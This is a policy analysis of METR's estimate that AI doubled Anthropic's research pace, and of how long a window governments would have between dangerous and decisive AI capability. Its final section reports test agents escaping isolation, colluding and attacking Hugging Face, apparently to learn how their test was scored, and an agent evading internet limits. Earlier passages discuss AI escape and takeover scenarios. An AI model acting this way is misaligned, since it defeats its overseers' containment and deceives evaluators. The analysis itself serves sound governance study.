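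*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, suggested that the company might have used more compute than usual for a larger type of model. If so, progress could fall back towards its former pace once compute returned to its trend. That was a reasonable suspicion, but METR, which had access to Anthropic's compute data, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

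METR's best guess is that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current increase in the pace of progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. If it actually rose only to 1.4, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

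According to the interviews, AI mainly assists people and does not yet replace them. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

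The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Evaluators seeking to confirm their own views would probably not have arrived at a figure of two.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can see that the benchmark scores rose faster, but they can't see most of METR's reasons for attributing the change to AI or find out which parts of model training accelerated the most.

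Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the withheld evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That is possible, since METR had seen the withheld evidence when it settled on a figure of about two. But METR also writes that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and its team disagreed about what to conclude. It acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

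Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a sensible reason to keep the details from competitors, but it does not explain why a government body bound to secrecy should not see them. McCandlish also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace in the coming weeks.

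The evidence on METR's independence is mixed. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

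Even with everything published, the benchmarks would still consist mostly of well-specified tasks that a computer or another AI model can mark. Since AI can practise such tasks by checking its own attempts, it may improve faster on them than on work where success is hard to define. One example of such work is choosing which experiment to run next, which is central to research. However, METR points out that the index has sometimes understated growth in AI's effects outside the laboratory.

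AI models are also becoming too capable for the tests to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, Understanding AI warned that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, because METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't complete. Many of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are approaching the point where nearly every new model passes them, which would make them too easy to measure how much better the latest model is.

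### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the METR report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Her calculation has three steps:

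1. AI capability depends on training compute as well as software. Compute grew no faster than before, so software had to supply all the extra speed. Cotra estimates that software progress became about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to between two and three times to allow for uncertainty.
2. Software progress depends on research labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which gives four to nine times.
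3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, keeping up the doubled pace might take about ten times as much effective labour.

In Cotra's comparison, each researcher would experience ten days for every day that passed outside. Her result is close to the estimate Anthropic's staff gave in informal polls, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. This agreement is weak support, because METR treats the polls, in which staff voted with emoji on Slack, as very loose evidence.

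The second step also depends on an assumption that economists have not settled. The required increase in labour falls to between 2.8 and 5.2 times if labour counts for two thirds of research effort and compute for one third, and rises to between 8 and 27 times if those weights are reversed. METR's finding is some evidence against Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic reading, in which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. If AI assistance caused most of the doubling, extra research labour must be useful without a matching increase in compute. But AI may have helped mainly by reducing wasted experiments, and there is a limit to how much waste a company can remove.

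Cotra then asks what would happen if better AI sped up researchers further, and their faster research produced still better AI. If acceleration compounds in this way, she says, the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. METR measured an increase in pace, but her conclusion depends on the pace continuing to increase. The table uses an invented example to show how much this difference matters. Its figures are years of progress at Anthropic's old pace, counting from October 2026.

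| Months later | The pace returns to the old rate | The pace stays at twice the old rate | The pace is twice the old rate at first and doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 18 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
| 24 | 2 | 4 | 15 |

Even in the last column, the first year brings only three years of progress at the old pace. Reaching superintelligence within a year would require either faster compounding or AI that is already within about three years of it at the old pace. The second condition depends on how good AI already is, which measurements of its rate of progress cannot settle.

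The evidence on compounding is mixed. In the same kind of poll a few months earlier, staff reported about half the gain from the Mythos 5 model. If the polls were reliable, this would suggest that AI's help was growing very quickly. METR also reports signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

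Part of Cotra's own argument gives a reason to doubt that acceleration will compound. If AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double, it has to grow even faster for acceleration to compound. That roughly requires r to be above 1, and METR did not measure r.

### Signs of a steadier trend

So far, the best public models are not improving much faster than before. They should be if AI were doubling the pace of progress throughout the industry. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis of its own index found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier analysis, with data up to December 2025, put the rise at about 15 points a year. The trend is fast by historical standards, but it shows no doubling in late 2025.

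The two results could both be right. Epoch's trend follows the best released model from any company, so a company that is behind could improve quickly without changing the trend much. The trend also leaves out models that companies use only internally. In Mowshowitz's account, the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that the acceleration is visible only when those models are included. If he is right, the public trend should steepen once Anthropic or its competitors release models of similar strength. If it doesn't, there will be good reason to doubt METR's estimate.

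METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, in which case some of the later gain was a return to normal.

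A change in training methods might also explain part of a temporary acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on that measure, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts, takes up a sizeable share of compute. A company that starts by spending little on a productive method can increase that spending very quickly, but only for a while. Rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning could be one of the causes other than AI assistance that mattered in late 2025.

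Revenue offers a check that does not rely on benchmarks, because customers pay for work that is useful to them. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Growth in the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it, without either company's growth rate needing to rise.

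The sceptic Ramez Naam sees no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. His reading deserves weight because these tasks are closer to actual research than most benchmarks are. If newer models are no better at them, AI has not yet become better at research, despite higher benchmark scores. This does not directly contradict METR. A model that can't finish a research project alone can still save a person several days of programming, and METR attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to this kind of help.

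The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas point instead to the rising cost of each unit of progress. If every improvement costs more than the last, companies can keep up the pace only by spending more, and investors may eventually refuse to pay. METR's result addresses part of this concern. Progress at Anthropic sped up while training compute grew no faster than before, so each unit of progress needed less additional training compute. But companies also pay to run large numbers of AI assistants and experiments, and whether the total cost per unit of progress fell is not clear from the published evidence.

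### Faster progress without an explosion

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research was rising in 2026 but still below 1. METR's findings are compatible with this estimate, because weak feedback can still produce a much faster pace.

Suppose people and new chips alone would deliver one unit of progress a year, and each unit makes AI useful enough to add another half unit. That half adds a quarter, the quarter adds an eighth, and so on, so the total approaches two units a year. In general, if each unit of progress adds a fraction *p* of another, the pace settles at 1/(1 − *p*) times what it would be without AI's help.

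| Feedback (*p*) | Pace at which progress settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | No limit in the model |

This simple model treats the feedback as constant and ignores delays. In it, a doubled pace corresponds to feedback of 0.5, halfway to the level at which progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. The doubling is therefore less alarming than Cotra's extrapolation suggests. But a steady result today provides only limited reassurance, because the table also shows that an increase in the feedback from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the pace from two to five times its original level, even without an explosion.

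One year of measurements from one company is not enough to tell whether the pace is levelling off at double its earlier level or starting to run away. With constant feedback below 1, the pace would eventually stop rising unless Anthropic expanded its staff or compute faster, but it would keep rising anyway if feedback were above 1. To tell which is happening, outsiders would need comparable scores for internal models over several more months, and the data on staff, experiments and AI use that Anthropic has so far kept private.

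METR also did not observe AI doing all the research, which is where most models of an intelligence explosion start. People at Anthropic still direct most of it. Davidson and Houlden's median guess was that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast. Cotra's reading of the METR report implies that software progress had already become two to three times as fast before full automation. This does not test the eightfold guess, but it makes a large speed-up easier to believe.

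## How long would the time between dangerous and decisive capability be?

Even if a legislature knew that the pace of progress had doubled, it could not tell how much time it had, because nobody knows how far AI still is from a decisive capability. But the length of the learning window can be calculated for different distances. Under assumptions that researchers take seriously, it could last less than a year or more than six years. The AI companies' own tests suggest that the window had opened by September 2026. If progress accelerates as the central estimates of r imply, a window that opened as the acceleration began would last perhaps 10 to 17 months, which is long enough to pass an emergency statute but much too short for an ordinary law.

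### When did the window open?

The best public evidence comes from AI companies' tests of new models against the thresholds they set for dangerous abilities. The results suggest several possible dates for the start of the period between dangerous and decisive capability.

| Date | What the company concluded | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
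| February 2026 | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High in cyber capability | Cyberattacks |
| August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra is at the next level, Critical | Cyberattacks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI concludes that Astra is at the Critical level | Cyberattacks |
| September 2026 | Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 has reached its CB-1 threshold | Known chemical and biological weapons |

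OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, because Astra actually carried out these attacks.

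September is probably too late a date for dangerous cyber capability, though. OpenAI had already written on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not include Astra, so less capable models could already do real damage, though in that case it was small.

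For weapons, the evidence goes back further but is less direct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says a model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Such a weapon could kill many people but society would survive it, so CB-1 fits the definition of a first dangerous capability well. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out a similar level of help from that model, which it released with stricter safeguards.

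In June 2026, in *Claude Fable 5*, and again in July, Anthropic wrote that it was treating its newest models as having CB-1 capabilities, which may mean only that it could not rule them out. In September, it wrote for the first time that it judged a model to have them. The change of wording may reflect better evidence or just different drafting. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and some practical skill, so a model can pass the threshold well before anyone is able to misuse it.

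The window therefore opened between May 2025 and September 2026. That 16-month range is longer than some of the windows calculated below, so a government that waited for the most certain date before acting could lose most of its time.

### Thresholds that companies notice late or redefine

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It measures acceleration rather than direct danger, but it shows how hard it can be to tell when any threshold has been crossed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

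On 10 November, Anthropic acknowledged in an amendment to its share-sale prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. But Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could not be confident about Mythos 5.2 when METR had just measured a near-doubling with a model of similar strength.

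If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic acknowledged it almost four months late. At the recent pace, software quality nearly doubles in that time. Later delays could be worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Companies can also redefine a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic's next threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, concerns new weapons of these kinds. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the definition used to be about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, but now requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one, but the new threshold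 sounds harder to meet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to its threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic admitted in June that judging models against the CB-2 threshold had become much less clear-cut than it was for earlier ones. In November it still placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. Part of its evidence came from a trial in which participants had 16 hours to work with the model on scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, points out that Anthropic relies heavily on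 labor-intensive tests. Such tests are hard to repeat quickly if new models arrive every few weeks.

These records give a rough idea of how long one step up in danger takes. About seven months passed between OpenAI's first model rated High in cyber and its first rated Critical. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its model would give serious help with known weapons, and almost 18 months later it still thought its best released model fell short of the next level. Danger can evidently grow much faster in one field than in another.

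### What would make a capability decisive?

No company has a threshold for decisive capability. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else, but they do not say how large a lead would make those checks fail.

Some of the disagreement is about what "decisive" should mean. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of a "decisive strategic advantage", which would be enough to dominate the whole world. Here, "decisive" means only enough to escape the control of existing institutions, which may take much less capability. An AI system that controlled the few officials able to switch it off would qualify, even if it still needed people to run the power stations.

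People who expect a short window tend to think hacking and persuasion could be enough to make a system decisive. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that might survive outside their developer's computers as networks that are hard to contain, and worry that someone with secret access to a leading system could use it to persuade key decision-makers. If hacking and persuasion are enough, a decisive system might be only a few doublings beyond Astra. But a system can be hard to remove without being in charge, as some computer worms have been for years.

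Others think a decisive system would need physical power, so it would have to wait for factories and experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect rapid industrial growth to begin fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first good robots. AI could shorten this stage by designing the robots and managing the human workers.

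If decisive capability required robots or weapons as well as software, building them would add time that better software might not remove. For example, if construction took two years and could start only once the software was ready, the window would be two years longer at any pace of software progress. Starting construction earlier would reduce the extra time, and a government using AI might need no extra time because it already has soldiers, missiles and factories. The need for physical means therefore offers more protection against a rogue AI system than against a state that uses AI to overpower its rivals or its own citizens.

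Whether a capability is decisive also depends on what capabilities everyone else has. Defenders can use AI to find and repair software flaws, so a system that would have been unstoppable in 2026 might be manageable in 2028. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace in cybersecurity, although organisations may be slow to install repairs. Biology looks less favourable to defenders because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

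Competitors with similar systems are another check on the leader. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. At 4.5 months per doubling, that is slightly less than one doubling. If the leader's software were doubling every two weeks and its competitors had not sped up, a four-month lead would amount to at least eight doublings, or a factor of 256. A lead that causes little concern today could then become decisive even if it stayed at four months.

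An irreversible disaster could also come before anyone has a decisive capability. Society might not recover if someone used AI to release a new and much deadlier virus, even if that person had no means of ruling anyone. The time to learn from smaller disasters would then end earlier than the definition of the window suggests.

### A worked example

The following illustrative calculation measures the distance between the first dangerous capability and a decisive one in doublings of software quality. It tries distances of three, six and nine doublings, though no evidence singles out any of these as right. For scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, counting both additional chips and better algorithms. That increase is 17 to 20 doublings and took about four years. GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions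 about law and science, which GPT-2 could not. Nine doublings are about half of the increase between the two models.

The first doubling takes 4.5 months in all three cases. In the constant case, every later doubling also takes 4.5 months. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, as in Chan and colleagues' model. In the slowing case, extra research labour helps less (λ = 0.8) and ideas become harder to find at about the same rate as in their model (β = 1), so each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before.

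The table compares these windows with approximate response times based on the historical cases. An emergency statute takes about two months from the shock to its first effects. An ordinary law takes about three years, including the drafting before a formal proposal and the time companies get to comply. A multilateral treaty takes about five years from the first session to legal effect, which is at the faster end of the usual range. The last three columns give the months left when the rule takes effect, so a negative number means the rule comes too late.

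| Pace of progress | Doublings to a decisive capability | Learning window (months) | After an emergency statute (2 months) | After an ordinary law (36 months) | After a multilateral treaty (60 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 3 | 10.5 | 8.5 | −25.5 | −49.5 |
| Accelerating | 6 | 15 | 13 | −21 | −45 |
| Accelerating | 9 | 17 | 15 | −19 | −43 |
| Constant | 3 | 13.5 | 11.5 | −22.5 | −46.5 |
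| Constant | 6 | 27 | 25 | −9 | −33 |
| Constant | 9 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 4.5 | −19.5 |
| Slowing | 3 | 16 | 14 | −20 | −44 |
| Slowing | 6 | 39 | 37 | 3 | −21 |
| Slowing | 9 | 75 | 73 | 39 | 15 |

The ordinary law arrives in time in three of the nine cases. Only the last case leaves time to revise it once, and that is also the only case in which the treaty arrives in time. If progress accelerates, an ordinary law arrives too late at every distance in the table. Small delays by the companies would not change this. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, Anthropic has slowed the development of its new models by six weeks and will review the delay in January. If every company did the same, an ordinary law in the accelerating case would still arrive about 17 and a half months late at best, instead of 19.

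An emergency statute would be in time in every row, but the table understates the delay, because the statute's two months are counted only from a visible shock. If the shock came a year into a 15-month window, the government would have three months left.

Even emergency procedures contain fixed delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that American regulators met to consider the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results. They suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings. In the accelerating case, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days, so AI software could become twice as good during the notice period alone.

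### What the example leaves out

The example starts at the recent pace of progress, without the initial speed-up that full automation would probably bring. Any such speed-up divides all the windows by the same factor. If software progress at Anthropic is already two to three times as fast as before, as Cotra estimates, the 15-month window would shrink to between five and seven and a half months. With the eightfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden take as their median, the three accelerating windows would last about six to nine weeks. An emergency statute would then be too late in the first two cases and barely in time in the third. Training time would probably prevent progress quite that fast.

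The supply of chips would also keep growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that compute for leading training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year. If additional compute and better software contribute equally to dangerous abilities, their combined effect doubles every two and a half months at the recent pace. Six doublings would then take about 15 months even without acceleration, compared with 27 months with better software alone. Limits on power and chip production might slow the growth in compute, but probably not soon enough to make much difference over such short periods.

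Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly. That could lengthen the time between dangerous and decisive capability if a system became decisive only after armies, banks and ministries had come to depend on it.

The first two omitted factors shorten every window, and the evidence for both is fairly good. Slow adoption and physical requirements could lengthen the window by years, but only if a decisive system needs factories or willing customers, and people disagree most about whether it does.

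### The timeline of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, offers a comparison that does not depend on counting doublings. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented the scenario as one plausible path, and some of them thought later dates were more likely.

| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
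| Late 2025 | OpenBrain's Agent-1 could give terrorists substantial help in designing biological weapons |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself to hacked servers and avoid detection |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is better at coding than the best human programmers |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human |
| October 2027 | A leak alarms the public, and the government joins in overseeing the company |
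| End of 2027 | In the ending where OpenBrain races on, Agent-4 has built a superintelligent successor loyal to itself |
| 2030 | The AI systems, which by then have a robot economy, kill humanity |

The length of the window in this story depends on which danger it is measured from. The superintelligent successor arrives about two years after AI can help with biological weapons, but only 11 months after the first system that might survive on its own. An ordinary law would come too late in either case. The public learns of the most serious problem in October, about two months before the end, which leaves the government just enough time for an emergency measure.

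The last two rows also suggest an answer to the dispute about physical means. In the scenario, the AI systems spend more than two years building robots after they can no longer be corrected. They don't need an army during that time because the government trusts them and gives them what they ask for. Someone who thought a decisive capability required robots would date the end of the window to about 2030 and conclude that there had been time for a law, even though the officials who could have enforced it were by then taking advice from the AI.

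In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz calculates that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic puts AI research several months ahead of the scenario. That supports the scenario's early dates but not its later ones. In the scenario, Agent-4 later makes a year's progress in a week, a speed-up about 25 times as large as the one METR measured.

### Pace, distance or an early warning?

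Of the three factors that could vary in the example, whether progress speeds up or slows down matters most, because it determines how much the other two can lengthen the window. With nine doublings between the thresholds, the window lasts 75 months if progress slows down and 17 if it accelerates. Increasing the distance from three doublings to nine adds 27 months at a constant pace but less than seven if progress accelerates. In that case, all the doublings after the ninth would together add less than two months.

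Strengthening society's defences gains less time when AI progress is faster. Better cybersecurity and larger vaccine stocks raise the level at which AI becomes decisive. At a constant pace, each extra doubling required adds 4.5 months. Late in an intelligence explosion, the same improvement in defences might gain a few weeks or days. It could still save lives, but it would not give a legislature much more time.

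Once progress accelerates, it matters much more whether the first danger appears before or after the acceleration begins. The table below shows the learning window in months for different starting points. Before the acceleration, each doubling takes 4.5 months.

| When the first dangerous capability appears | 3 doublings to decisive | 6 doublings | 9 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three doublings before the acceleration | 13.5 | 24.0 | 28.6 |
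| As the acceleration begins | 10.5 | 15.1 | 17.2 |
| Three doublings into the acceleration | 4.6 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

The six doublings after dangerous capability appears take two years if it appears three doublings before the acceleration starts, but less than seven months if it appears three doublings after.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mildly encouraging. Models that could help with weapons and cyberattacks seem to have arrived before AI could do all of AI research, so the order of events in the bottom row is probably wrong. The top row may be too optimistic, because METR finds that progress at Anthropic had already sped up by the time OpenAI rated Astra at the Critical level.

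An early start helps only if institutions use the time. If the window opened in May 2025 and lasts 28.6 months, the longest period in the last table, about 18 months had passed by November 2026. That would leave less than 11 months, which is too short for a law that takes three years.

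## Did the AI incidents of 2026 make institutions learn, and how fast?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. This was almost 14 months after the earliest date the learning window may have opened. The attack was a nearly ideal warning shot because it did little harm, its cause became clear within days, and nobody could blame a criminal.

AI companies changed their behaviour within weeks. The US government took about ten weeks to produce a voluntary accord and an agreement to talk to China. Congress had passed no AI safety law by 1 December, although members introduced two bills within two days of learning what had happened. The November elections made a law more likely but left Democrats well short of the votes to override a presidential veto.

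### What happened

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant to keep the roughly 1,200 agents isolated, but METR investigated in August and found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thinks they attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

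On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest breach about three months after it happened. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and on 20 September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Michael Parekh, 2026) reports that by the end of that month companies and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for.

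### How long each response took

The table counts from 21 July, when OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the attack.

| Response | Date | Weeks after disclosure | Whom it binds | Did the incidents cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Less than 1 | Nobody unless it becomes law | Probably |
| Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Less than 1 | Nobody unless it becomes law | No, it was already under way |
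| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 18 August | 4 | OpenAI, by its own choice | Largely |
| Anthropic announces pauses in riskier training and tests | 31 August | 6 | Anthropic, by its own choice | Largely |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | September | 6 to 10 | Mainly AI auditors | No, both date from 2025 |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | 25 September | 9 | Nobody legally | In part at most |
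| White House accord with six companies | 29 September | 10 | Nobody legally | Probably in part |
| Federal AI safety law | None by 1 December | 19 so far | – | – |

The companies could move first because they needed nobody else's agreement. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. The breach was one reason, but OpenAI had also said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

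OpenAI responded faster the second time, if the Press Trust of India's account is right. The agency reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI had paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models within five days of the September incident. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites, which would mean OpenAI took much longer to respond. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

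If OpenAI's account is right, its response time fell from four weeks to less than one, which looks like what Nye calls simple learning. But the first pause did not prevent the September incident, and a company can end a pause at any time. Two weeks is also far too short to help a legislature catch up.

California followed in September with SB 813 and AB 1405, but legislators had introduced both bills in February 2025. The state's two-year legislative session ended on 31 August, and the governor had until 30 September to act on the last bills, so the legislative calendar explains the timing at least as well as the breach does. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits, but certification would have been voluntary. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet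 standards of conduct.

The state rules that bind developers more directly are older still. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), a June document from Rep. Trahan's office, already lists safety laws for the most advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. A similar bill in Utah died in the state senate after the White House wrote in February that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

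The United States announced the channel with China after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The two governments agreed on it within nine weeks of the breach, faster than the eight months it took to agree on a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. But the summit also dealt with tariffs, and the two governments had already held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The breach probably made talking more urgent but probably didn't determine the timing. The channel may help the two governments tell an accident from an attack, but it doesn't oblige either of them to prevent accidents.

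Four days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It may still be somewhat useful as a first draft of a law, because the companies would find it awkward to oppose duties they had publicly accepted.

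### Why Congress had passed nothing

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the act would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down. Companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. Some of the text probably existed before the disclosure, because two days is very little time to write such a bill.

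The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, had a longer history. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, began with a draft in April and published a version in June. The breach that week gave their supporters a new argument. In a press release from Trahan's office, the Republican Erin Houchin cited it as an example of what companies should not keep secret.

For a while the Senate also seemed close to acting. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 29 September, 19 days after the first article, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in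 Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. It said Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, had explained that the two parties did not yet agree on the text.

As with the Baruch Plan, there was a draft but no agreement. One long-running dispute was about preemption, where federal law overrides state laws. The June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, and more than 200 state legislators signed a letter against it.

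The draft kill switch bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a structured test, and at least one of the models was unreleased.

It is less clear whether the FRONTIER Act would cover the breach. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the Act counts "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, which might include the breach, but it counts a model deceiving its developer only when this happens outside a designed evaluation. The breach also fell into a grey zone in Europe because the EU AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release, according to Parekh's summary of a New York Times investigation.

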